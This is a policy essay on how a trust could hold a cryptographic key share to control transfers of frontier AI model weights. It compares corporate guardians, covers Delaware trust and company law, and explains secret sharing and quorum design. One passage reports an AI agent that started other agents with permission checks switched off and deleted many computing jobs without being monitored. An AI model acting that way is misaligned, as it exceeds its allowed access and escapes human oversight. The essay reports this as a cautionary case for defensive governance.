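The Foundation and the Trust both choose a majority of a company's directors, but the Foundation has a very large financial stake and the Trust has none. The stake gives the Foundation money for its own lawyers and technical advisers, whereas the Trust has to ask Anthropic for resources. The stake also makes refusals expensive. If withholding a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation's directors decide which causes receive the money, so they may be reluctant to give up profits even though they own little or none of the stake themselves.

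The two bodies also differ in how many of their members sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only OpenAI Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

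Shared directors have an advantage, because a Foundation director who objects to a plan can vote against it at the company, while Anthropic's trustees have to persuade the directors they elected. But a key share is supposed to make someone else decide as well. If the same people approve a transfer as company directors and then unlock the weights as Foundation directors, the key adds little. Anthropic's separation of trustees from directors is better for this purpose.

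OpenAI's arrangement allows stronger public enforcement than Anthropic's. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and could act if the Foundation neglected its mission. Anthropic's Trust answers to the company and to certain long-standing stockholders, who have little reason to sue trustees for being too agreeable.

However, Fried and Reiter warn that attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to intervene. Attorneys general can also agree to weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement.

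The Foundation can also stop a release directly. OpenAI's chief executive or his designee normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can overrule that decision. Anthropic's Trust can act only through its directors, though the certificate that Fried and Reiter read before the listing also gave it a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. OpenAI's committee is a better legal model for a custody agreement than the Trust's existing powers, because it can refuse a particular action without first winning a board vote.

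No other AI company is publicly known to have a trust that elects its directors, though a private company could have one without announcing it. In a May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which self-appointed guardians could override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic's guardian is the only trust among the three, and OpenAI's is a non-profit corporation. Sutskever and Murati, who were at OpenAI during its crisis, did not adopt such a structure at the companies they later founded.

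### How Ben & Jerry's directors lost control

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it accepted an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block some uses of the trademark. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

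For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. Guardians can therefore have some influence over costly decisions, at least while both sides want to avoid a public fight.

That changed in July 2021, when the board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer. The directors wanted to announce this without promising continued sales in Israel. But the staff who ran the company's website ultimately answered to the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, and he added the promise to the statement published there.

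In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit from the licensee who made Ben & Jerry's in Israel. It gave him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors had tried to end his licence, but they didn't sue until 5 July, after the deal had closed, so he owned the rights before a court could consider their objection.

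The directors later lost their seats in the dispute. In December 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by 23 January, leaving two with links to the parent company. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026), Ben & Jerry's also alleges that Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

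Under the original rules, only a majority of the independent directors could ask to remove one of them. Magnum got around this protection by changing who was eligible to serve. A company could do the same to a trustee who held a key share, for example by introducing a new security clearance or training requirement, unless the custody agreement fixed the qualifications.

In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' second lawsuit and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel) reports that the judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue for missed payments on their own behalf. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation,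 a charity that the company funds, is also a plaintiff. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports that the foundation sought to join after its funding stopped.

Fried and Reiter argue that the independent directors harmed Unilever and also defeated their own aims. The evidence that they defeated their own aims is strong, because the manufacturer ended up with more secure rights than before. The harm to Unilever is harder to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the 2021 announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that month. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

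The Ben & Jerry's dispute also differs from a disagreement over weights. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical social mission, which concerned things like sustainability and farming. A trustee who refused to send a dangerous model to an insecure data centre would be much closer to the purpose of the job.

### Patagonia and the Danish foundations

The Patagonia Purpose Trust has the same basic legal form as Anthropic's Trust. In 2022, the Chouinard family, which owned the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave all the voting shares to the trust and all the non-voting shares to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit. Fried and Reiter note that the family still guides the company, the trust and the collective.

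Patagonia has no outside investors, so nobody who bought shares to make money can oppose the trust. It is a useful example of how to separate voting control from profits, but not of how trustees behave when a refusal would cost stockholders billions. The family's continuing role also makes a serious clash between trust and founders less likely.

Denmark has many more comparable owners, known as industrial foundations. These are non-profits that own a business and usually aim, above all, to preserve it. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by such foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012.

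| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that left the data and were later registered as closed | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets financed by owners' capital | 52% | 42% |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation, percentage points) | 11.6 | 15.0 |

The difference in ownership stability remained about 3.5 points after the researchers controlled for size, performance, industry and other factors. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, after adjusting for the larger number of managers at these companies. Foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, against 38 for the others, but the main results held when the researchers compared them only with large companies. Their closure rate was also lower than that of family-owned companies, but this difference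 was not statistically reliable.

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. A company can evidently do well for a long time under an owner with no personal interest in its profits.

The evidence calls for caution, partly because nine industrial foundations helped to fund the research project behind the 2018 study, as *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed. The comparison also cannot prove that foundations caused the differences, because cautious founders may be more likely to set up foundations. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) describes the research on such owners as "limited, but growing".

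The studies contain almost nothing about emergencies. Annual accounts do not show whether a foundation's board could meet at short notice, or whether it ever refused an urgent request from managers. The foundations also differ from a keyholder in their aim, because they want the company to survive, while a keyholder may have to refuse something the company badly needs. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that the foundation controlling the drug maker Novo Nordisk has little reason to quarrel with investors, because it depends on the company's profits to fund its grants.

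### When others can leave or take the asset

OpenAI's directors controlled the company but could not make its employees stay. Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the brand but could not stop its owner from transferring part of it. In both cases, the directors' opponents won without first winning in court, because they could leave or transfer the asset.

A key share would have been most useful in a dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could transfer trademark rights by signing a contract, but weights that needed the trustees' share would stay locked while a court considered the case. This protection fails if a partner already has a usable copy. In 2023, a key held by OpenAI's board would have barely restrained Microsoft if Microsoft could copy the weights from its own data centres.

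Departing employees are harder to stop. They could not unlock the old model, but they would know how to train a similar one, and a rival with enough computing power could hire them to do it. Not having the key might delay them by months. Anthropic's employee vote gives staff a formal say over one director, but they can still resign if they dislike what the trustees do.

The scope of a refusal affects how many people would join such a revolt. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, every employee had reason to worry about the company's future. If trustees refuse only to send one copy of the weights to one partner, the company can keep serving its customers and most employees keep their jobs and prospects, so few would be likely to resign. Holding a key that the company needed every day would be riskier for the trustees, because a refusal could shut down the business and unite staff, investors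 and customers against them.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can remove them | Who can sue to enforce its duties or rights | Asset or votes | Result when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | Its existing directors | Its existing directors | State attorneys general | Full control and part-ownership of the business | Reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days |
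| OpenAI Foundation since 2025 | Its existing directors | Its existing directors | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | About 26% of the equity, and the votes to appoint every company director | Obtained delays to models; its role before the Hugging Face attack is unknown |
| Anthropic's Trust | Its trustees, after consulting the company | Trustees can decline to renew a term; a court can remove for serious breach; stockholders may be able to replace them through an override | The company and certain long-standing stockholders | Votes for four of seven directors, with no economic stake | No public clash with management |
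| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | The independent directors | Formally, the independent directors; in practice, Magnum forced them out with new rules | The directors, on limited claims of their own | Oversight of the mission and brand, but no ownership | Could not stop the transfer in Israel, and lost their seats |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | The Chouinard family guides it; detailed rules not established here | Not established here | Probably an enforcer named in the trust document | All the voting shares | No outside investors to test it |

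## Writing a legal mandate for trustees to hold a key share

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost much of their second lawsuit because the merger agreement had not given them the right to bring it. Trustees with a key share could lose the same way unless a legal document states what they may refuse and who must respect the refusal. Trust law determines whether they may hold a key share and who can sue them over it, and company law determines whether Anthropic can bind itself to accept their decisions. Delaware law is permissive on both points.

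### Trusts without beneficiaries

English judges were wary of trusts that had a purpose but no beneficiaries, since nobody could go to court if the trustees misused the money. In the leading case, Morice v Bishop of Durham (1804), a woman had left money for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved of. The court refused to uphold the trust because no one could have enforced it and a judge could hardly have told a proper use from an improper one. Judges also disliked tying up property for ever. They made an exception for charities, which the attorney general could supervise, and allowed a few small trusts for graves and pets.

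Many American states have since relaxed the rule. Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, allows non-charitable purpose trusts but lets courts enforce them for only 21 years. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes how lawyers have used such trusts to own businesses, so that the people making decisions don't profit from them. It finds some of the Code's restrictions a problem. A 21-year limit would be ample for one AI model's weights but too short for a trust meant to outlast many models.

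Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, whose current text CounselStack reproduces, upholds a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", whether or not the trust has a beneficiary. The rule began in a subchapter titled "Cemeteries", which the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Amending Titles 10 and 12 of the Delaware Code* renamed "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes". The legislature revised the section in 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust, so legal guides from 2023, when Anthropic set up its Trust, may describe an older version.

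Keeping full copies of certain weights inside a company unless stated conditions hold would almost certainly qualify as such a purpose. A judge could also apply it more easily than "the long-term benefit of humanity".

### Who could sue a trustee for refusing

Section 3556 calls the person who can hold the trustees to the trust's terms an "enforcer". The trust document can give that person the exclusive right to sue. If it names nobody, the Court of Chancery appoints an enforcer. Unless the document provides otherwise, people with an interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general public interest is not enough. The court would therefore reject a request from a citizen worried about AI, though an institute with a contract to test the company's models might have a better argument.

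Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce it, so the company could quickly sue a trustee who refused its request to use the key share. The complaint would be easy to write because the trustees' purpose covers profit as well as the mission, and a refusal that loses the company a large deal can look like neglect of profit.

The company might not bring such a suit, because the board controls its litigation and four Class T directors could decline to sue the trustees who elected them. Stockholders would not need the board's permission, but the agreement requires them to have held a stake of a certain size for a minimum period. The founders have owned stock since the beginning and may well qualify, depending on the size required. The holding period probably excludes an investor who buys shares in order to sue.

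The statute also treats an enforcer as a fiduciary, someone who must put the trust's purpose before their own interests, unless the trust document changes that. Founders who sued to force through a deal that would enrich them could then be accused of abusing the role. Anyone advising the trustees should check whether the trust agreement, exhibit 99.1 to the registration statement, keeps this default.

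Judges rarely overrule a trustee's honest, informed judgement if the trust document gives the trustee discretion. The weights would also stay locked during a court case unless the judge issued an interim order to use the share.

A custody mandate should add an enforcer, such as a university or a retired judge with a budget for lawyers, who has a reason to sue trustees who are too compliant.

### Holding a share without owning the weights

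The weights would remain Anthropic's property. A trustee with one share could help decrypt them or refuse, but could not read, run or sell them. Moving ownership to the trust would achieve little more and cause a lot of trouble. The trust would have to license the model back to the company and might have to answer claims about what the model did. Delaware also requires a stockholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, and the weights might meet that threshold.

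The mandate also needs to establish who owns the share. Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* (2010) separates fiduciaries from "agents", including custodians and escrow agents, who hold property belonging to somebody else. If the trustees held the share only as Anthropic's custodians, the company could argue that they had to return it on demand. Escrow agents are harder to dismiss because they release property only when agreed conditions occur, but they usually have little room for judgement. The mandate should therefore state that the trustees hold the share in trust for the custody purpose and that the company has no right to get it back.

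A trust also needs property, and it isn't obvious that a key share, which is a secret number, counts. Anthropic can avoid the question by transferring other assets along with the share: the device that stores it, a sum of money, and the contractual right to refuse.

### The Moelis litigation

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Trustees who can stop a transfer of weights take over a small part of that authority. For a long time, it was uncertain how much of its authority a board could give up by contract.

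On the eve of its listing in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, that required his approval for most company decisions. Almost nine years later a stockholder, the West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, sued. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the challenged provisions void under section 141(a). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) reports that the court recognised the provisions would have been valid in the company's charter. Ken Moelis was the majority stockholder when he signed, so he could probably have put them there.

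Other listed companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The contract cannot contradict the certificate or include a term that would be illegal in a certificate. The directors' fiduciary duties still apply.

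On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Moelis decision because the fund had sued too late. The court held that the provisions were at most voidable, so they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The fund's claim arose in 2014, and Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* explains that the court measured the delay against a three-year limitation period. The court did not decide whether the provisions violated section 141(a). Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* notes that it also did not apply the new section, because the legislature had not made it retroactive.

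A custody contract signed now could rely on section 122(18) and would not need the Supreme Court's ruling, but it would still carry some risk. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the court left room for "as-applied" challenges, which contest the use of a power in particular circumstances. A stockholder could accept the trustees' general power to block transfers and still sue over one refusal that looked spiteful.

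The ruling is also a reason to publish the contract. If courts use the three-year period as a guide, a contract signed in January 2027 would become hard to challenge after January 2030, but a court might allow a later challenge from a stockholder who could not have known about the contract. The published version could omit details that would help a thief. Rijo describes the rule that let Anthropic black out parts of the commercial agreements it filed if those parts were confidential and not material to investors. The locations of safes and the names of technicians would presumably qualify.

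### Four places to write the veto

The mandate is strongest in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which could give Class T stock a right to consent before a full copy of a frontier model leaves the company. Cooley's *Description of Capital Stock*, a template for companies preparing to list, explains that a class of stock votes separately on any charter amendment that would worsen its special rights. Delaware grants this vote even to stock that normally has no vote, so the Trust could block an ordinary amendment to its consent right. The drafters should make the clause cover changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", because Delaware courts have sometimes allowed a merger to remove a class's rights without a class vote.

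A charter right has drawbacks. The board would have to propose it and the stockholders approve it, so the founders would have to agree. The right to refuse would also disappear or change hands if the Class T stock did. KSL reports that Anthropic's filing allows for both.

A contract between Anthropic and the Trust is much quicker to make, since it needs only the board's approval and the trustees' signatures. The Class T directors could supply the votes, but it would be safer if some of the other directors also voted for it, in case a stockholder complained that the Trust's appointees had made a deal with the Trust. The board could not cancel the contract alone. However, the stockholder override also covers the main agreements between the Trust and the company, and it might apply to a custody contract too. A change to the certificate might also make the contract unenforceable under section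 122(18).

Amending the trust agreement would give the trustees authority, instructions and legal protection, but it would not be enough on its own because it would not bind Anthropic. The new instructions would also be easier to change than the Trust's purpose. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows changes to the purpose only through a court procedure or by consent under another section. By default, that consent has to include every serving enforcer, which gives Anthropic a say over the trust that oversees it.

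The last possibility is a separate custody trust whose only job is to look after the share. Its founding document could leave out the stockholder override and name enforcers from outside the company, any one of whom could then prevent the trust from being changed by consent. The custody trust would still need a contract with Anthropic. Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders, and a custody trust might not be one, so the simplest solution is probably a three-way contract in which the Trust signs as a stockholder and the custody trust is the body whose consent the company needs.

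| Route | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Right attached to Class T stock in the certificate | The board and stockholders, with the Trust's class vote, unless an override or a merger gets round it | Weeks at a listed company |
| Contract with the Trust | Both parties together; possibly stockholders through the override or a charter change | A day by agreement, weeks by vote |
| Amended trust agreement | The trustees with the stockholders, or a stockholder override | Days if the founders' votes are enough, otherwise weeks |
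| Separate custody trust and contract | Whoever its document names, including the outside enforcers | As long as it takes to get every signature; a court case could take months |

These are the times it would take to undo the veto lawfully. Managers who had another way to read the weights could break any of the four promises in an afternoon.

A company that wants to begin soon should probably start with the contract and promise in it to put the charter right to stockholders at their next meeting. The separate trust offers the best protection from an override, but it needs another set of trustees, who could take a long time to find. The company may also be unwilling to give a share to people its stockholders can't overrule.

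### Clauses the mandate needs

The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) is a model for some of the drafting. Meta set up the trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The agreement contains separate powers to hire help, consent to actions by the company that runs the Board, deal with legal claims and pay expenses. That company is not Meta, so the agreement is a guide to layout more than to substance. A mandate for a key share should cover at least the following.

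- Acts that need the share. One possible wording is: "The Company shall not move a complete copy of Covered Weights outside the Listed Facilities, or make such a copy readable elsewhere, unless the Keyholder has used its share for that purpose." Ordinary service to customers would continue without the trustees. The definition of covered weights should include fine-tuned versions and late checkpoints, the copies saved during training, because the last checkpoint is nearly the finished model.
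- Grounds for refusal. A short list works better than a general appeal to humanity's benefit. It might include an insecure destination, a recipient who could pass the weights on, a transfer that the board has not approved, and a serious risk of catastrophic misuse.
- Time limits. The trustees might have 72 hours for a planned transfer and four for an emergency, such as a fire at a data centre. Silence should send the request to an alternate. The contract could treat silence as consent, but the weights would stay encrypted until somebody supplied a share.
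- Access to information. When the Trust asks for information, Morley and colleagues note, Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company could keep that right if the mandate made missing information a ground for refusal. Managers would then gain nothing by holding back an awkward report.
- Outside advice. The trustees should choose their own lawyers and security engineers. Anthropic could insist on background checks and confidentiality, but not pick the names.
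- Indemnity. The company should pay the trustees' legal costs as they arise, including when it is the one suing them. A deposit made in advance is safer than a promise.
- Removal only for cause. Losing the share, leaking it, taking a bribe or repeatedly failing to answer would be good causes. The clause should state that a refusal is not one, and that nobody may add new qualifications for trustees already in office.
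- Succession. Each trustee needs a named alternate who has already passed the checks. If the Trust ends, the share should go to another outside keyholder.
- No second key. Anthropic must promise not to keep a readable copy, encrypt another copy under a different key or issue replacement shares without the trustees. An outside auditor should check this at least once a year. The promise is worth little if nobody looks.

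Meta's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) has a useful rule for removals. Meta can remove the chair from that role only for breaking the rules that go with it, and only if the corporate trustee, a professional trust company, agrees. The former chair remains a trustee. Anthropic's Trust already has a comparable institution, an Administrative Trustee in Delaware whose narrow duties keep the Trust under that state's law. With wider powers, it could confirm that there was genuine cause before anybody removed a keyholder. It could also keep the records, and it would remain in place when individual trustees die or take other jobs.

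The nine clauses should come with an express right for the trustees to sue Anthropic and to ask for an immediate injunction.

### What a refusal could cost a trustee

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $183 million a day. If a refusal held up a tenth of that for 30 days, the lost revenue would be:

$183 million × 0.10 × 30 ≈ $550 million

Few individuals could pay a judgment of that size, and insurance might not cover it. An indemnity helps with lawyers' bills, but the trustees also need a clause that prevents personal liability from arising. Section 3303 of title 12, set out in the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020), lets a trust document restrict or eliminate trustees' ordinary duties. Delaware law does not let the document excuse wilful misconduct, so a trustee who sold the share would remain liable.

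The Trust could also be liable as a stockholder. Since 2025, Delaware's company statute has treated anyone entitled to choose a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder, and controlling stockholders can owe duties to the company when they use their control. Exercising a contractual veto is usually safer than using control over the board, but the contract should still state that the trustees may refuse on the listed grounds even if refusing costs the company money.

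### Trustees who abuse the veto

One objection to these protections is that they would let a handful of people whom the public did not choose obstruct one of the world's most valuable companies, with little fear of dismissal or damages. They might agree to unlock a model only if Anthropic dropped a customer they disliked. They might refuse every request to avoid being blamed if an approval led to disaster. A foreign government that had compromised one of them could keep the company from moving its weights out of a data centre under attack.

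Trustees could use a veto over something valuable as a bargaining tool, even though they could not use the model themselves, as a rogue executive might. The objection is therefore a good argument against a broad veto. An approval right like Ken Moelis's, which covered most of what a company does, would have been hard to defend if five outside trustees had held it.

A narrow veto is easier to check for misuse. The trustees should give written reasons for each refusal, tied to a ground on the list, and a retired judge or another agreed reviewer should be able to examine those reasons within days. If the reviewer finds that a refusal falls outside the listed grounds, the decision should pass to the alternates. Letting the reviewer order the unlocking would be simpler, but the managers would then need to persuade only one person, and the trustees' refusal would be only advisory.

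The veto should also expire after a set period for each model. Today's frontier weights will probably be unremarkable in three years. By then, refusing to move them would protect very little but would still give the trustees bargaining power. The trustees could ask the reviewer to extend the period for a model that was still dangerous.

A trustee could still give a respectable reason for a bad refusal, and a reviewer may not be able to tell. A company that finds this risk unacceptable can require several outside keyholders to agree in order to block a transfer, but managers who want a dangerous transfer would then need to win over fewer keyholders.

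## Splitting the key and setting the quorum

The way engineers split the key determines how many keyholders the managers must persuade. Most designs start from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, and a small version can be worked out using only school algebra.

### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

Suppose the key is the number 7, and a company wants three keyholders, any two of whom can recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and each share is the height of the line 7 + 3x at a different point:

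- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

Two points are enough to fix a straight line, so any two holders can work out its height at x = 0, which is the key. Holders 1 and 2 do this by doubling the first share and subtracting the second:

2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7

The other two pairs use different multipliers and also get 7.

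Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from its share alone. A share of 10 fits a key of 7 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a key of 0 with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and every other key up to 10 with some slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely. Cutting a password into pieces would be much weaker, since each piece leaves less of the password to guess.

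If the company wants three holders to agree, the software adds an x² term, because three points are needed to determine a parabola. Real keys are nearly 80 digits long, so nobody can try every possible one.

### Unlocking a file without rebuilding the key

The basic scheme is weakest when the key is needed, because the holders must bring their shares to one computer, which rebuilds it. Whoever controls that computer can save the key and use it again without asking the holders. The computer that made the key could also have kept a copy.

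Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define it as a scheme in which a set number of parties can jointly decrypt a message, and any smaller group learns nothing about its contents. Each holder uses their share on their own device and sends only the partial result.

The same small numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that a locked file comes with the number 2, and that opening it means raising 2 to the power of the key, modulo 23. Holder 1 sends 2¹⁰, which becomes 12, and holder 2 sends 2², which is 4. The rule for combining them is the same as before, except that doubling becomes squaring and subtraction becomes division:

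12² ÷ 4 = 36, which becomes 13

Raising 2 to the 7th power gives 128, which also becomes 13. The file opens, although nobody has sent 10, 2 or 7. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could work back from 12 to the share of 10, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do that with numbers of realistic size.

The holders can also create the key jointly, so that no single machine ever has all of it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes three sites that did this to analyse medical data together. Each site kept a secret share, and all three had to help decrypt each result. The results matched an unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths, so the method evidently works on real data. Requiring every share is riskier for a key that has to last for years, because losing one share would make the key unusable.

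Because the weights take up terabytes, engineers would encrypt each copy with its own ordinary key and use threshold decryption only to unlock that short key. Each copy would then need a separate approval. The short key appears in full on the receiving machine, so the trustees' own engineers should check that machine first.

The US standards agency NIST is still working on standards for threshold schemes, and Brzuska and colleagues point out that researchers have defined the security of these schemes in different ways. The Trust should therefore ask a supplier exactly which attacks its product withstands.

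### What a share can guard

A key share cannot protect weights that are already decrypted on the machines serving customers. *AI Security Priorities* describes a partial remedy, confidential computing, which runs the model in a secure enclave like the one in the OpenMined trial. The processor also issues a signed proof of which software is running there, so the keyholders' devices could release a key only to machines with the right proof. The chip vendor normally manages the keys in such systems, so an outside trust would need a different arrangement. A sealed device that could run the model but never output its weights would give stronger protection, but it is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resistant to tampering by a powerful state would alone take 18 months to four years.

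For now, key shares are best suited to rare acts, such as exporting a full copy to a partner, moving weights to a new site, or opening a sealed backup. Each involves an encrypted file that nobody needs to read until the keyholders have reviewed the request. Training is as poor a fit as serving customers, because it constantly reads and rewrites the weights.

Managers who were refused a sealed file could still try to copy the weights from the machines that serve customers, so a share is useful only if getting data out of those machines is also hard. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the environments where its weights are kept. A two-terabyte model that takes 27 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second would take more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic has not published its actual limit.

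If managers can raise the limit on their own, they can bypass the trustees. The Trust's share could protect the limit too, because threshold schemes can produce digital signatures as well as decrypt files. Network equipment could reject any new limit or newly approved site without a signature that required the Trust's share. The company would then have to let outside engineers confirm that the equipment enforced this rule and that the company had encrypted the weights under the agreed key.

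### Who approves access to weights now

Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to model weights, but both are employees. According to its February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, so that a single compromised person or account is not enough. The report lists nine other notable controls, including hardware security keys and hourly logins for privileged accounts.

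The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these protections are meant to withstand. Anthropic defines them as insiders with standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That seems to include most people who would use the approval procedure. The second approval is a sensible defence against a stolen password, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop a determined executive with a cooperative subordinate.

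rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds little change six months later. The later report still lists two-party approval, and still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of its ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has exceptions. rud.is also describes an incident in which an employee's AI agent, following outdated instructions, started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring them, and the company found out only after one deleted a large number of computing jobs. A custody arrangement could fail in the same way if an old script or a forgotten account still had a path to the weights.

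Other developers describe similar rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logging and multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026, when tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks in April by adding measures against insiders, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. None of these descriptions mentions an approver from outside the company.

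Some of Anthropic's current projects would make outside approval easier to add. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) reports plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". In October it added goals for the physical security of its own data centres. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could help an auditor confirm that a machine is running an approved copy. The trustees receive the unredacted roadmap, so they may already know enough to judge whether a key share is practical.

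### Optional and required shares

In a 3-of-5 scheme, the Trust, the board, the chief executive, the head of security and an outside research institute might each hold one share. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the Trust. If the board sides with the chief executive and the head of security, they can open the weights even if the Trust and the institute both object. The Trust can block access only if at least two other holders also refuse.

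Giving the Trust more shares can solve this, but it can also give the Trust too much power. Suppose there are n shares, any k of them open the weights, and the Trust has t. The Trust has a veto if the remaining shares fall short of a quorum:

n − t < k

The Trust can open the weights alone if it holds at least as many shares as the quorum requires. With three shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, it could open the weights alone and also stop the other holders from opening them without it. With two shares in a 4-of-5 scheme, it could stop the others but could not open the weights alone.

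A cleaner method is to first divide the key into two parts, both of which are required. If the key is 7, engineers can choose a random number, such as 5, as the Trust's part, and the company's part is the difference, 2. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. Each side can then use Shamir's scheme to divide its part among several people, and the Trust can change its internal rules without changing the company's.

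| Arrangement | Can the others open the weights without the Trust? | Can the Trust open them alone? | If the Trust loses everything it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, Trust has one share | Yes | No | The others can still open them |
| 3-of-5, Trust has three shares | No | Yes | Nobody can open them |
| 4-of-5, Trust has two shares | No | No | Nobody can open them |
| Two required parts, one for the Trust | No | No | Nobody can open them |

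The board's share needs particular care because the Trust elects most of the directors. In the first example, the Trust and a board that followed its wishes would need only the institute to open the weights over the managers' objections. In another dispute, the board might side with the chief executive, for example if one of the Trust's seats were empty. Anyone checking a scheme should therefore count the board's share with the Trust's when testing whether trustees could abuse their power, and with the managers' when testing whether managers could bypass the trustees. The scheme should pass both tests, so that its safety doesn't depend on the board being independent of either group.

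An optional share still helps if a fire or an attack destroys other shares, and a trustee who sees every request can raise the alarm. But if the purpose is to stop managers from moving weights on their own authority, the Trust's share has to be required every time.

### Reaching enough trustees

A required share makes the company depend on the trustees to answer. Suppose that the Trust's part is divided among its trustees, that three of them must use their shares, and that each is reachable in time on 90% of occasions, independently of the others. With all five seats filled, the chance of reaching at least three is:

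10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

The three terms are the chances of reaching exactly three, four and five trustees. Their sum is much lower when seats are empty, and the Trust has had empty seats for most of its existence.

| Trustees in office | Chance that three can answer | Chance that two can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.1% | 99.95% |
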